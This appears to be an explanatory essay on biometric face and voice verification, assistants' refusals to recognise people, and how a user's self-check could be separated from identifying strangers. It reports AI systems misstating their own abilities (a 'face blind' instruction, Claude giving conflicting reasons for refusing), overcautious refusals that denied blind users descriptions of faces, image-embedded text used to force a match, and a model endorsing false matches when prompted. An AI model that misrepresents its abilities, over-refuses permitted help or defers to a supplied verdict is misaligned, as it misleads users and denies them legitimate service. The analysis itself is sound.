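# Checking that a face or voice is the user's own: biometric matching and the refusal to recognise people

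## What a system must establish when a user says "this is me"

Biometric recognition is the automated recognition of people from biological and behavioural characteristics, such as the shape of a face or the sound of a voice. This definition is close to the one in ISO/IEC's *Information technology — Vocabulary — Part 37* (2022), the international standard for the field's terms. Call centres use biometric recognition to check callers, and phones use it to unlock. Generative AI has added another possible use, because software can now turn one photograph into a video of a person speaking, or a short recording into a cloned voice, whether the user is that person or a stranger with a copy of the file. One way to tell which is to compare the likeness (a recognisable image, video or voice of a real person, recorded or generated) with a sample already known to be the user's. Many general assistants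 (conversational AI models such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini that accept images or audio) decline to make such comparisons on privacy grounds.

Suppose Ruth, who has an account with a general assistant, uploads a portrait, writes "this is me" and asks for a video of the person in the portrait reading out a short message. This is an ordinary request. In November, Google's video editor began building speaking avatars from a single uploaded photo, according to *Creating your own avatar in Google Vids just got a lot easier* (Mehta, 2026). Previously, users who wanted an avatar of themselves had to scan their face from several angles and record their voice.

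Now suppose that Dan, a former colleague, copies the same portrait from a company website and sends it from his own account with the same three words. The assistant receives the same file and the same sentence, so if it relies on those alone, it must treat both people the same way. Studying the picture more closely does not help, because it shows what somebody looks like but doesn't show whether that person sent it. NIST's *Glossary*, part of the US standards agency's guidelines on digital identity, uses the term "claimed identity" for a declaration like this that nobody has yet validated or verified.

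### Three links between the user and the picture

To tell Ruth from Dan, the system needs something from outside the request. Usually this is a reference, a sample of the account holder's face or voice that the system recorded at enrolment. To confirm that the person at the device is the person in the portrait, the system then relies on three things being true: the person at the device is the account holder, the reference came from that account holder, and the submitted likeness (here the portrait) shows the same person as the reference. Comparing faces tests only the third.

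Login ties the person at the device to the account. NIST defines authentication as proof that someone possesses and controls one or more authenticators, such as a password or a cryptographic key, bound to the account. Controlling a password doesn't show whose face is in an uploaded image. If Dan sits down at Ruth's unlocked laptop and uploads her portrait, the portrait matches her reference and the system makes a video of Ruth on Dan's instructions. An attacker who hijacks her logged-in session can do the same remotely. A more accurate face matcher wouldn't prevent either, because the match is already correct.

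A failure at enrolment does longer-lasting damage. Suppose Dan opens an account and enrols by playing a video of Ruth to the camera. From then on, the system treats every picture of Ruth as a picture of the account holder, and each later match upholds the original fraud. ISO/IEC call what he has created a "fraudulent biometric enrolment data record". Enrolment can also cause errors without fraud. If Ruth's husband enrolled his own face on an account they share, her portrait will fail to match, and the system will wrongly reject her as a user even though it has compared the faces correctly.

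Providers try to prevent people from enrolling someone else's face or voice. Google's *Create and use an avatar in Gemini Apps* requires the account owner to make the recording, with no other people or pictures of faces in the background. Microsoft's *Use cases for Speaker Recognition* describes an activation phrase that speakers read aloud before enrolling their voice, so that a customer could not easily use recordings to enrol somebody without that person's knowledge. The phrase shows that the person took part only if the voice is live, and Microsoft's *What is speaker recognition?* warned that the software was not meant to tell a live speaker from an imitation or a recording. The same page announced the service's retirement in September 2025.

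The comparison itself can fail in either direction. The system may accept a portrait of Ruth's sister, or reject Ruth's own because she enrolled ten years ago and has changed since. (ISO/IEC call the second problem reference ageing, and note that error rates generally rise with the age of the reference.)

Some products need fewer steps to establish that a face is the user's own. Meta's *How to create images and videos of yourself or others*, a guide to its Meta AI and Vibes apps, tells users to take a photo of themselves in the app. They can then put themselves in a new video by writing "me" or "myself" in the prompt. There is no separate portrait to compare, so the system relies on the account and the enrolment. Meta also lets users upload three more photos, and for these the question of whether the faces match arises again. Synthesia, a company that makes avatar videos, removes the need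 for an earlier sample. According to its *Photo Avatars Content Moderation*, the user uploads a photo and then records a short consent video that includes a spoken passcode, and the company checks that both show the same person. The new video serves as the reference, so the company doesn't have to rely on a sample recorded months earlier.

### The terms for a comparison and its errors

The table gives the basic terms, with Ruth's request as the example. The scores are invented.

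| Term | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Verification | A one-to-one comparison that answers "is this the person they claim to be?" | The system compares the portrait with Ruth's reference and nobody else's. |
| Identification | A one-to-many comparison that answers "who is this?" by searching a set of known people | The system searches all enrolled users for the face in the portrait and returns Ruth's name. |
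| Enrolment | Recording a user's face or voice and tying it to their account | Ruth turns her head in front of her phone, and the system files the recording under her account. |
| Reference | The enrolled sample against which the system compares later pictures or recordings | The recording Ruth made on her phone. |
| Template | The stored numbers that a system has computed from an enrolled face or voice | A list of 512 numbers filed under Ruth's account. |
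| Threshold | The similarity score at or above which the system declares a match | With a threshold of 0.60, a portrait that scores 0.71 matches. |
| False match | A match between two different people | Ruth's sister scores 0.63 against Ruth's reference. |
| False non-match | A failure to match a person with themselves | Ruth's own portrait, taken in deep shadow, scores 0.55. |

Microsoft gives "Is this Anna speaking?" as an example of voice verification and "Who is speaking, Anna, Isha, or Jing?" as an example of voice identification. NIST's guidelines use "verification" differently, to mean confirming that an applicant holds the real-life identity they claim, so the word can refer to checking documents as well as faces.

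The numbers in a template come from a neural network that converts a face or voice into a list of numbers called an embedding. Embeddings of the same person lie close together. According to *Soft Redaction of Image Provenance via Zero-Knowledge Proofs* (2026), current face recognition networks produce lists of 128 to 512 numbers. An embedding becomes a template when the system stores it for later comparison. A stored photograph can be a reference, but under the ISO/IEC definitions it is not a template.

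In the ISO/IEC standard, two samples are "mated" if they come from the same person, and they "match" if the system decides that they do. Somebody has to know from non-biometric information that samples are mated. A verified claim is therefore one that has met a threshold, and according to the standard, confirmation "does not determine truth". Another note in the standard states that biometric claims in general can be neither proven nor refuted with certainty.

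Testers measure the two kinds of error as rates. The false match rate is the share of comparisons between different people that the system wrongly accepts, and the false non-match rate is the share of comparisons of a person with themselves that it wrongly rejects. The false match rate is roughly an impostor's chance of getting his video only when the system compares two different people. If Dan uses his own account, enrolled with his own face, he needs a false match between Ruth's portrait and his reference. But if he uses Ruth's account, or enrolled with her face, the portrait and reference both show Ruth, so the system matches them correctly and Dan gets his video without adding to either error rate.

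The meaning of "false acceptance", another common term, depends on whether the person claims to match a sample or claims not to, as the trade publication Biometric Update explains. If someone who has enrolled before says "I have never enrolled here" and the system misses their old reference, it falsely accepts their claim because of a false non-match. "False match" and "false non-match" avoid this ambiguity because they describe only the comparison, not the claim.

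### Who is depicted and who may authorise the use

Suppose the system has good reason to think that the portrait shows Ruth and that Ruth is asking. It must still decide whether to make the video, and the standards treat that decision as separate from verifying her identity claim. ISO/IEC define acceptance as allowing a transaction on the basis of a verified claim and the operator's mandatory business rules. A system can therefore verify Ruth's claim and still properly refuse her request, for instance because she wants to pose as a bank official. NIST likewise defines "authorize", a decision to grant access, separately from authentication.

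Synthesia makes the same distinction in practice, requiring both an identity match and clear, informed consent. Moderators may reject a submission in which the right person appears but seems confused, coerced or uncertain, none of which a similarity score measures.

Other people may have rights in the picture as well. *Soft Redaction*, which proposes cryptographic checks on the use of images, distinguishes rights in an image as an asset from the rights of the individuals it depicts. A photographer might hold the asset rights in Ruth's portrait, while Ruth holds rights as the person depicted. Under the proposal, people would register a template of their face together with terms for its use, and others could test whether an image contains that face without learning the template. A match would show the person who wants to use the image whose terms they have to honour, but would not itself give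 them permission.

Permission also has limits of purpose and time, which a biometric match cannot detect. In *Can AI be Consentful?*, Pistilli and Trevelin (2025) argue that people can agree to an initial use of their data for AI training but cannot meaningfully consent to all the outputs that may follow, or to how far those outputs spread. They write about training data, but at least part of their argument also applies to an enrolled face. If Ruth lets Dan use her likeness in a birthday greeting, she has not agreed to appear in an advertisement, but her face will match her reference equally well in both.

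A non-match is just as poor a guide to permission, because someone who looks nothing like Ruth may have her consent to make a video of her. Meta lets users decide who may generate images and videos of them: only themselves, followers they approve, all followers they follow back, or everyone. Google added a similar arrangement to Gemini in October 2026. According to ETV Bharat's *Google Gemini Personal Avatars* (2026), owners can invite others to use their avatar and withdraw that access later.

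Someone may also act on another's behalf, as when Ruth's assistant prepares a training video for her. HeyGen, another avatar company, allows this in its guide *Recording your Consent Video*. The person who will appear must record their own consent, but can do so remotely by scanning a code with their phone. The identity check then applies to the person who authorises the request rather than the person who makes it. ISO/IEC's definitions allow for such cases, since the person who makes a biometric claim need not be the one whose data the system holds.

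Checking a face against the user's own reference doesn't help when a parent wants to use a picture of their child. A father who wants to animate a picture of his four-year-old may be the right person to give permission, since the child cannot, but the face in the picture is the child's. A correct check will therefore always find no match, which doesn't show whether he can give permission.

### Match, refuse, or take the user's word

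A system can handle Ruth's request by matching the portrait against an enrolled reference or a fresh recording. It goes ahead only if the score meets the threshold and its other conditions are satisfied. Synthesia works this way, and HeyGen requires the person in the consent video to be the person in the avatar footage. Google's *Create, use & manage your avatar* lists checking that a real person is giving permission for an avatar of themselves as one possible use of the face and voice recordings. Matching needs the links to hold, and it requires the provider to handle face or voice data.

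A system can also refuse uploads of realistic faces altogether. *Mapping the Stochastic Penal Colony* (2026) reproduces an early policy for DALL-E, OpenAI's image generator, which barred users from uploading any realistic face, even their own or that of someone who had consented. When OpenAI launched its Sora 2 video model in September 2025, the model's safety document, *Sora 2*, announced similar restrictions on image uploads that show a photorealistic person and on all video uploads. A provider that refuses in this way only has to detect that an upload contains a realistic face, so it needs no reference or comparison, and it turns away both Ruth and Dan. By contrast, an assistant that declines only to recognise the face, and then makes the video anyway, has in effect taken the user's word that the face is theirs.

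Systems that take the user's word usually require an attestation, often a ticked box, that the likeness is the user's own or that they have permission to use it. By March 2026 OpenAI had moved to this approach for photos of people. OpenAI's *Creating with Sora safely* (2026) allowed users to upload such photos, including those of family and friends, after attesting that they had the consent of those featured and the rights to the media. The company withdrew Sora the following month. Vyond's *Tips for Photo to Avatar* describes a box that users of its video software tick to confirm their right to use a photo, authorise Vyond to generate video from it, and accept that the result may serve as source material for other videos. An attestation addresses permission directly, so it can cover the friend, the agent and the parent. It doesn't establish who is in the picture, so it can't prevent Dan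 from ticking the box in Ruth's place.

A single product may take more than one of these approaches. Google Vids accepts an uploaded photo for a custom avatar, and the steps Mehta lists don't include a face scan. Vids also offers everyone with a personal Google account a "personal avatar", which users create by scanning a code and which Google describes as "restricted to the account holder's likeness".

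## Why general assistants refuse to recognise faces and voices

If a user had given GPT-4 two photographs in September 2023 and asked whether they showed the same woman, it would have declined to answer. OpenAI had trained the model to refuse such comparisons, as well as requests to name strangers, even though a system must make the same comparison to check that a face is the user's own. Other developers built similar refusals in several ways.

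### How developers build a refusal

The bluntest method alters the picture before the model receives it. In 2023 OpenAI masked faces in the images that blind testers sent to GPT-4, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI doesn't want GPT-4 to be used for facial recognition*. Microsoft's Bing Chat told users it would blur a person's image "for privacy reasons", and Google's chatbot Bard, the forerunner of Gemini, deleted uploaded pictures of people. Users cannot reword a prompt to make a model recognise a face it never received, but masking also prevents the model from describing a smile or a beard.

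Developers can also train the model to refuse. A model such as GPT-4 first learns from a huge collection of text and images, many of them from the internet, and comes to associate some faces with names. The developer then trains it further on the kind of answers it should give. OpenAI's *GPT-4V(ision) System Card* (2023), the safety document for the version of GPT-4 that accepts images, includes an example from a related category of refusals, in which the user sends a photo of a person and asks "What is this person's personality type?" and the desired answer is "I'm sorry, I can't help with that." This training changes how the model tends to respond but doesn't reliably erase what it learned earlier, so rewording the request can sometimes get a name from a model that has just refused to give one.

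A third method is the system prompt, a set of instructions that the developer places before a conversation. Developers can change it without retraining the model, but it works only where they insert it. Anthropic's *System Prompts* (2026) explains that the prompts for Claude, the company's assistant, apply to its website and mobile apps but not to the API, the interface through which other companies' software uses the model.

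Finally, a separate program can check the model's output and block it. OpenAI does this with GPT-4o's voice.

### The refusals of 2023 and 2024

OpenAI tested GPT-4V on public collections of photos of celebrities and members of Congress, and on photos of its own employees, who stood in for private and semi-private people. It reported that it could get the model to refuse more than 98% of requests to identify people, and could reduce its accuracy to 0%.

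The second figure, a score of 0%, suggests that the model was declining to answer rather than failing to tell faces apart. OpenAI describes its accuracy tests as multiple choice with five options, so a model that guessed blindly would score about 20%. OpenAI had also tested whether the model could name prominent people from a single image, and whether it could pick out an individual from one or more pictures when given a reference image. The second test is close to what Ruth needs, and it doesn't depend on her being famous.

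Under "identity", OpenAI's list of refused requests included asking who is in an uploaded picture and asking whether two uploaded pictures show the same person. Understanding AI's *We need to talk about facial recognition*, written in the week of the release, confirmed that the public version declined both kinds of request, even for famous people.

The refusal extended to voices in August 2024, when OpenAI's *GPT‑4o System Card* (2024) described a model that takes in and produces speech directly. OpenAI trained it to refuse to identify people by voice but still identify them from the words spoken. For example, the model should name Abraham Lincoln if a stranger reads out "four score and seven years ago", but refuse to identify a celebrity reading out a random sentence. The table gives the share of test cases in which the model behaved as intended.

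| Test cases | Early GPT-4o | Deployed GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| The model should refuse to identify the speaker | 83% | 98% |
| The model should comply, as with a famous quotation | 70% | 83% |

Even after training, the model still fell short in about one in six of the cases where it should have helped.

The same document describes a voice comparison that OpenAI runs itself. In rare cases during testing, GPT-4o began to speak in a voice resembling the user's. OpenAI therefore allowed only preset voices, which it had created with voice actors, and added a classifier that checks the audio as the model speaks and blocks it if the speaker doesn't match the chosen preset. In English, the classifier caught every meaningful deviation in OpenAI's tests, and about 4% of its alarms were false. So OpenAI was willing to check a voice against a known reference for a narrow purpose, even though it wouldn't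 let users ask whose voice they were hearing.

In its system prompt of 12 July 2024, quoted in *Anthropic Release Notes* (Willison, 2024), Anthropic told Claude to respond as if it were "completely face blind". Claude was never to name anyone from their face or imply that it recognised them. If the user said who the person was, Claude could discuss the named individual but could not confirm that the picture showed them. Under this rule, Ruth could write "this is me" and Claude could continue on that basis. But it couldn't tell her that a second picture also showed her, because that would imply that it could tell her apart from other people by her face.

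### What the rules allow in late 2026

The face-blind passage no longer appears in the prompt for Claude Fable 5.1, which Anthropic published on 1 September 2026. The closest instruction in Anthropic's *System-Prompts für Claude Fable 5.1* (2026) is that Claude shouldn't use a name the user hasn't given, even one it could infer from an email address, because it can't verify who someone is. Anthropic may still use the older instruction, however. Willison points out that the published prompt leaves out text the company adds for particular features and tools. The prompt also mentions an "image_reminder" that Anthropic may insert into a conversation, but doesn't give its wording.

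The refusal remains in Anthropic's *Vision*, the current guide for developers who send pictures to Claude, which states that Claude "cannot be used to name people in images and refuses to do so". The guide explains that developers can send several images at once and ask how they differ, but it doesn't specify whether Claude will judge if two of them show the same person. Claude can't generate or edit images, so Ruth couldn't get her video from Claude alone in any case. She could still ask it about her portrait, or use it inside another company's video-making software.

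That company would have to follow Anthropic's *Usage Policy*, which took effect on 12 November 2026 according to ConductAtlas' *Anthropic API Usage Policy*. It prohibits the misuse or collection of biometric data without permission, and facial recognition to track people without their consent. It exempts analysis that people have agreed to, including in "consumer apps where a user has opted in". A check that Ruth requests on her own picture seems to fit this exemption. But the policy governs what customers may do with Claude, and Claude can still decline a use that the policy permits.

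OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026), in force since 20 November, prohibit face recognition databases built without the consent of the people in them, and real-time remote biometric identification in public spaces. They also prohibit using someone's likeness without consent in ways that could confuse people about what is authentic. They do not list one-to-one checks of a consenting user as prohibited. If Dan uploads Ruth's portrait and writes "this is me", he breaks the likeness rule, but OpenAI cannot detect this from the rule alone.

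It is harder to say how OpenAI's current models respond to such requests. In its *Model Spec* (2025), which sets out how its models should behave, OpenAI commits to protecting individuals' privacy and rules out the use of its models for mass surveillance. The vision section of the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes general tests with disallowed combinations of text and images, but gives no figure for requests to identify people. The 98% refusal rate was measured on a model that is now three years old, and it may no longer hold.

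Google has moved further from Bard's blanket refusal. By 2025 Gemini readily named celebrities and politicians in photographs that ChatGPT and Claude declined to identify. For videos of its users, Gemini relies on the avatars they have enrolled. Amazon's Nova models still refuse to identify or name people in images, documents or videos, according to AWS's *Image understanding limitations*.

When a user says "this is me", the published rules mostly leave the assistant free to assume this is true. Neither Anthropic's nor OpenAI's usage policy forbids the assistant from checking the claim with the user's agreement, or guarantees that it will.

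### The reasons for refusing, applied to a user's own face

Stalking is the clearest case for refusal. Understanding AI gives the example of a woman in a bar who declines to give a stranger her number. With a face search app, he could photograph her, learn who she is and turn up at her home or workplace the next day. The harm comes from what he learns. Ruth learns nothing new about who she is from a self-check, and if Dan is honestly enrolled on his own account and checks Ruth's portrait, he learns only that it doesn't match him.

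The same reasoning does support refusing to compare two arbitrary pictures that a user uploads, because the man in the bar could compare his snapshot with one profile picture after another until he found a match. In a self-check, one side of the comparison is always the account holder's reference, so the stalking argument is much weaker, provided that the system enforces this restriction.

OpenAI gives surveillance as a reason for refusing to identify voices. The equivalent worry for faces centres on companies such as Clearview AI, which sells a face search engine to police and claims to hold 30 billion images. Kashmir Hill, a journalist who wrote a book about Clearview, told Understanding AI that the company's database set it apart, since the algorithms had become fairly easy to obtain. In 2023 GPT-4 had no comparable database. The Decoder noted that it recognised OpenAI's chief executive,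 Sam Altman, but not people with few pictures online. It was therefore least able to name from memory the people with the most privacy to lose.

A self-check needs only one reference per user, not a collection of strangers' faces. But a popular assistant's references would add up to a very large database of faces, each tied to an account. The provider, or anyone who broke into its systems, might be able to search it. Surveillance therefore remains a serious objection to self-checks, but it applies more to how the provider stores and uses the references than to what Ruth can ask.

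Bias applies to self-checks more directly. In the GPT-4V card, OpenAI cites earlier research showing that face recognition systems perform unequally across racial groups, and warns that some groups could still be harmed more even if accuracy were equal. When a system identifies strangers, this bias can lead it to give someone the wrong name. In a self-check, it could make the system reject genuine users from one group more often than others. A provider would need to measure both kinds of error for each group before relying on the check. Refusing to run the check for anyone avoids that inequality but denies everyone the service.

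Biometric law also applies to a user's own face, so a provider may need proper consent before it collects facial geometry, though consent is easier to get when the user making the request is the person in the picture. A company can evidently refuse to recognise faces in conversation and still decide that biometric checks are worth the legal risk elsewhere. The Next Web's *Anthropic's new privacy policy collects biometric data from flagged Claude users* reports that Anthropic collects facial geometry from users it has flagged, through the identity-verification firm Persona. The policy took effect on 8 July 2026 and applies only to consumer accounts, according to Anthropic's *Updates to our Privacy Policy* (2026).

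Another reason for an assistant to decline is that it may match faces poorly. A face matcher should give the same result whichever picture comes first. When testers showed GPT-4V several state flags and asked which state to move to, it favoured whichever flag came first. Testers also got early versions of the model to follow harmful requests written inside images, so someone might be able to add text to a portrait telling the model to declare a match. OpenAI added defences against such text before release. Anthropic warns that Claude can't determine whether an image is AI-generated and may make mistakes with low-quality or very small pictures.

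These tasks differ from comparing faces, so they don't show how often an assistant would get Ruth's question wrong. But if it replies "yes, that's you", she gets no score, threshold or measured false match rate. This is a good reason to leave the comparison to a dedicated matcher and let the assistant act on the result, but it doesn't support the wider claim that nobody should compare Ruth's portrait with her reference.

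### What blind users lost

The clearest evidence of how refusals disadvantage users comes from Be My Eyes, which builds tools for blind and low-vision people. In March 2023 it began working with OpenAI on Be My AI, which used GPT-4V to describe photos taken on a user's phone. Nearly 200 blind and low-vision people tested it until early August. By September there were 16,000 testers, who requested an average of 25,000 descriptions a day in total. Be My Eyes had about 500,000 blind and low-vision users overall.

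Testers found that the model made errors, sometimes with great confidence. One reported that it had described a menu item that wasn't there. OpenAI says it noticeably reduced the number and severity of such errors during the trial. Be My Eyes still warned people not to rely on the tool to read prescriptions, check ingredients for allergens or cross the street, and it let users switch from the AI to a human volunteer.

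Testers also repeatedly asked what people they met or saw on social media looked like, and how they themselves looked in pictures. OpenAI acknowledged that a sighted person gets this information by standing in a public space or looking in a mirror. One tester described how much it had meant to hear descriptions of family members, including some who had died.

During the trial, however, OpenAI's system could blur faces or leave them out of its descriptions. Be My Eyes' *Image to Text AI and Blurred Faces* (2023), posted on 18 September, called the result "frustrating and disappointing" for users. Blind people found it hard to check their own appearance or enjoy family photos. The organisation stressed that it was asking for basic description, and accepted that identification raised complicated legal issues that would take longer to resolve. It also warned that the app might refuse some pictures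 of people entirely while the two companies looked for a solution.

A week later, OpenAI announced that it was designing safeguards to let Be My Eyes describe people's faces without naming them. OpenAI hoped one day to find a way for blind people to identify others as sighted people do, while addressing concerns about privacy and bias. It also left open whether visually impaired users should receive special consideration in the rules on images of people.

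Neither organisation reported what share of testers had asked for descriptions of faces, so the trial doesn't show how common the demand was. It does show that a rule against recognition can easily block requests that don't require recognition. A blind woman who points her phone at herself to check whether her hair is tidy already knows whose face it is. OpenAI's planned change would help her do that, but it wouldn't help her find herself in a folder of old group photographs. That would require a system to compare the faces with a reference picture of her, which a strict refusal to match faces rules out even when she is looking only for her own face.

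### Whether "face blind" is an honest answer

In its 2024 prompt, Anthropic told Claude to reply as if it couldn't recognise anyone from an image. If the model could recognise some people, Anthropic was telling it to pretend that it couldn't.

There is a reasonable case for treating every face the same way. If an assistant said "I don't know" about strangers and "I won't say" about people it recognised, its refusal would reveal that the person was well known, and a persistent user would learn that it was worth trying again. A uniform response reveals much less, which is presumably why the prompt forbade Claude even to imply that it recognised someone.

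An assistant can behave consistently without saying anything false about itself. It can say "I don't identify people from their faces", which describes a rule, instead of "I can't recognise faces", which is a claim about ability. The two are easy to confuse. Anthropic lists its ban on naming people under "Limitations", next to Claude's trouble with counting objects and judging positions, and uses both "cannot" and "refuses" to describe it. OpenAI's training also did little to encourage explanations. For requests about illicit acts and requests for unsupported conclusions about people, it counted only short refusals as correct in style.

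*Contextual Identity Laundering*, a 2026 post on the forum LessWrong, describes asking Claude Opus 4.6 to identify a writer from a photograph, and then asking why it had declined. Claude first replied that it lacked the capability "with any face, ever". Later in the same chat, it said that it had refused because of safety policy, not a limit on capability. This informal test by one person with a handful of photographs doesn't settle which answer was true, but it shows that users can't rely on the assistant's own account of why it refused.

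A developer who believes that a model can't compare faces may not guard against it doing so, and a user who believes this has no reason to question the policy. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* argues that people need to understand how and why AI treats them as it does, so that they can question it. By that standard, an assistant that declines to compare Ruth's two photographs should tell her that it is following a rule. She could then ask for an exception for her own face, or look for a service that offers one.

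## Whether confirming a user's own face can be kept apart from identifying strangers

A provider might accept that Ruth has every right to a check of her own face and still refuse to offer one, for the sake of other people. The argument is that offering the check also means offering identification. To check her claim, the provider needs a comparer, a program that tests whether two faces belong to the same person. Anyone who can run a comparer over a stack of captioned photographs can find out who a stranger is by trying the photographs until one matches.

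Checking that a face is the user's own almost certainly requires a tool that compares faces, and that tool can also identify strangers if the user supplies both pictures. Suppose Dan takes a snapshot of a woman on a train who is wearing a company lanyard, and downloads 300 captioned staff portraits, including hers, from the company's website. He uploads the snapshot with each portrait in turn, which a short script can do for him, and asks whether the two show the same person. If the tool makes no mistakes, he gets 299 noes and one yes, and can read her name off the caption without the assistant having named anyone.

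A rule against naming people therefore leaves a gap. In *Seeing Candidates at Scale* (2026), a study of political images on Instagram, GPT-4o usually declined to name a person but answered when researchers asked whether a particular politician was present. Dan may not need a name either. *MultiPriv* (2025), a privacy benchmark for models that accept images, treats "identity linkage" as the core threat, where a model connects scattered pictures and documents to one individual. If Dan can connect the woman's anonymous dating profile to a photo from her children's school fair, he has learnt something she kept private, even if neither page gives her name.

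The conclusion is the weak part of the argument. A tool that compares two faces can identify strangers only if someone can use it on strangers' faces, and the provider decides who can do that. If the provider let users compare any faces, the tool would also become less reliable for searching as a user tried more faces, because each comparison adds another chance of error.

### How a small error rate grows in a search

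Let f be the false match rate. A single comparison between two different people avoids a false match with probability 1 − f. If the comparisons are independent, N of them all avoid one with probability (1 − f)^N, so the chance of at least one false match is

1 − (1 − f)^N

A reasonable value for f is 1 in 10,000. *Position* (2026), a paper on age-estimation software, reports that NIST and the FIDO Alliance (an industry group for login standards) allow at most this rate for face verification. At that setting, the best matchers reject fewer than 1% of genuine pairs.

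| Different people compared (N) | Chance of at least one false match | Average number of false matches |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01% | 0.0001 |
| 300 | 3% | 0.03 |
| 1,000 | 9.5% | 0.1 |
| 10,000 | 63% | 1 |
| 100,000 | over 99.9% | 10 |

A matcher built for one-to-one checks is more worrying for privacy when it is used to search a small set of portraits. With 300 staff portraits, Dan has only a 3% chance of a false match, so the matcher works very well as a search tool. With 10,000 portraits, it works badly. If the woman isn't among them, every match is wrong, and he can expect about one. If she is, he will probably get her and, on average, one other person, with no way to tell which is which.

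A stricter threshold would reduce false matches, but it would also reject more genuine ones. To bring the chance of a false match among 10,000 people down to 1%, f would have to be about one in a million. In *Foundation versus Domain-specific Models*, Sony, Farmanifard and colleagues (2025) tested AdaFace, a widely used face matcher, on IJB-B, a difficult collection of photos and video frames. AdaFace matched 94% of genuine pairs at a false match rate of 1 in 10,000, but only 73% at one in a million. A provider that wants to let Ruth through on her first try will sensibly choose the looser threshold, which makes the same matcher less reliable for searching.

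The formula is only a rough guide because the comparisons aren't independent. They all use the same snapshot, and if it is blurred enough to resemble many people, it will produce many false matches at once. The average number of false matches is still N × f, but the value used for f may be too low for the faces being compared. Argueta, Bowyer and colleagues (2026) point out in *What Happens to Accuracy When Photo Lineups Contain Non-Mated Rank-One Images* that accuracy depends most on how many people in the collection share the pictured person's demographic group. Adding men makes it harder to search for a man but barely affects a search for a woman. Gathering likely candidates for a particular face also makes false matches more likely, because it in effect selects lookalikes.

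Larger collections also contain closer lookalikes, which fool people as well as software. Argueta and colleagues used mugshots of Black men as stand-ins for suspects. Participants studied photos of a suspect and later saw a line-up of six other people. One of the six was the closest lookalike found in a gallery of 500, 5,000 or about 24,000 images. The larger the gallery, the more likely participants were to make a wrong identification, and the more confident they were in it. Dan can't count on his own eyes to catch a false match, because even professionals commonly get 10–20% of one-to-one face comparisons wrong in ideal conditions, according to *Understanding the influence of design-related factors on human–AI teaming*.

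Another weakness of search tools is that the best match in a collection may only be the least bad one. Testers therefore measure separately how often a search returns somebody when the right person is absent. *Accuracy and Fairness of Facial Recognition Technology in Low-Quality Police Images* (2025) counts every such match as a false positive. A threshold on the score doesn't fully solve this problem. *Rank-1 Identity Consensus Predicts Gallery Enrollment in 1:N Face Matching* (2026) found that agreement on the top-ranked identity was a better guide than the score to whether the person was in the collection.

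### A check with only one face to compare against

The obvious reply to the argument is to have the system always compare the submitted likeness with the account holder's reference, so that the user can't choose both faces. The set of known people then contains only the user who is asking. If Dan is honestly enrolled on his own account, he can submit his snapshot and all 300 staff portraits, but he will get 301 non-matches and can't compare the images with one another.

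The provider can restrict this further by returning only a yes or no, without the match score. If Dan could see the score, he could make small changes to a picture, keep the ones that raised the score, and continue until the picture passed.

It also needs to limit attempts, because the formula applies to self-checks too. Suppose Dan wants to animate a stranger's face by passing it off as his own, and doesn't care whose face it is. If he submits portraits of 10,000 different people, there is a 63% chance that at least one will pass as him. A limit of five attempts a day cuts his chance on any one day to 0.05%, but if he uses all five every day for a year, his chance of at least one match is about 17%. A daily limit should therefore come with a cap on total failures.

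Finally, the provider can keep the matcher outside the conversational model. The assistant can send the matcher a picture and receive a result, but it can't change the reference, whatever the prompt says. Ordinary access control then enforces the restriction more reliably than training the model to refuse. With all these limits in place, the provider could still use the matcher to search for strangers, but the user couldn't.

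Understanding AI suggested a law that would ban identifying strangers but let people identify those they already know, so Google Photos could still group the faces in a user's library. A reader commented below the article that face recognition is safer when the user supplies the set of faces and very dangerous when the app does. A rule based on this distinction would cover Clearview but not Dan, who supplied the 300 portraits himself. The reader also suggested limiting the size of the set, but a one-to-one matcher works best on small sets. The self-check is narrower than either proposal because it allows only one person in the set, who must be the user.

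### What happens if the assistant compares the faces itself

A provider could have the assistant compare the two pictures itself instead of using a separate matcher. Researchers have tested vision-language models, which are general models that accept both pictures and text, on this task and compared them with dedicated matchers trained only on faces.

In *Benchmarking Multimodal Large Language Models for Face Recognition*, Otroshi Shahreza and Marcel (2025) asked 27 open models whether pairs of photos showed the same person. Half did, so guessing would score 50%, and several models did no better. In *Vision Language Model Fusion for Explainable Face Recognition*, Estrada-Real, Alapatt and colleagues (2026) asked four newer open models for a similarity score on each of 200,000 pairs. Testers can then choose a threshold and calculate the equal error rate, which is the error rate at the threshold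 where false matches and false non-matches are equally common. In the table, lower figures are better, and LFW is Labeled Faces in the Wild, a widely used public collection of photos from the web.

| Study | Measure | Best general model | Best dedicated matcher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Otroshi Shahreza and Marcel | Wrong answers, LFW | 6.7% | 0.2% |
| Otroshi Shahreza and Marcel | Wrong answers, photos taken up to 30 years apart | 31% | 1.7% |
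| Sony and colleagues | Genuine pairs missed at 1 in 10,000 false matches, large web collection | 50% | 0.7% |
| Estrada-Real and colleagues | Equal error rate, LFW | 1.3% | 5.6% |
| Estrada-Real and colleagues | Genuine pairs missed at 1 in 10,000 false matches, LFW | 21% | 6.1% |

Gemma 4's win over the dedicated face matchers on equal error rate is surprising, and it probably overstates how well the general model compares. The dedicated matchers missed about 6% of genuine pairs at both the strict and very strict thresholds, while Sony and colleagues found that AdaFace missed less than 1% on LFW at the very strict one. Because the matchers' error rate hardly changed with the threshold, the problem may lie in the inputs, perhaps crops that contained the wrong face. Even so, Gemma 4 missed a fifth of genuine pairs at the strictness a login check requires, likely in part because general models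 tend to give scores in steps of 0.05, which is too coarse for a fine threshold.

Öztürk, Otroshi Shahreza and Marcel (2026) found the same problem in *Demographic Fairness in Multimodal LLMs*. Only four of the eight models that gave usable scores could meet even a false-match limit of 1 in 1,000. The best general-purpose model had an equal error rate of 8.5% on IJB-C, which averages about 20 images per person, but 34% on a collection with fewer than four. Ruth's request, with one portrait and one reference, looks more like the harder case. The models' biases also differed from those of dedicated matchers. On IJB-C, five of the eight had their highest equal error rate for white people, so a provider couldn't assume that fairness tests of older systems apply to these models.

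The wording of the question also affects the answer. Sony and colleagues gave GPT-4o 200 pairs of faces, half of which AdaFace had misjudged. When they asked neutrally whether the faces belonged to the same person, GPT-4o got all 200 right. When they gave it AdaFace's verdict and asked it to explain why that was correct, it got 116 right and accepted 44 of AdaFace's 50 false matches. A user who writes "this is me" also supplies a verdict, but a dedicated matcher doesn't process that text, so it can't affect the result.

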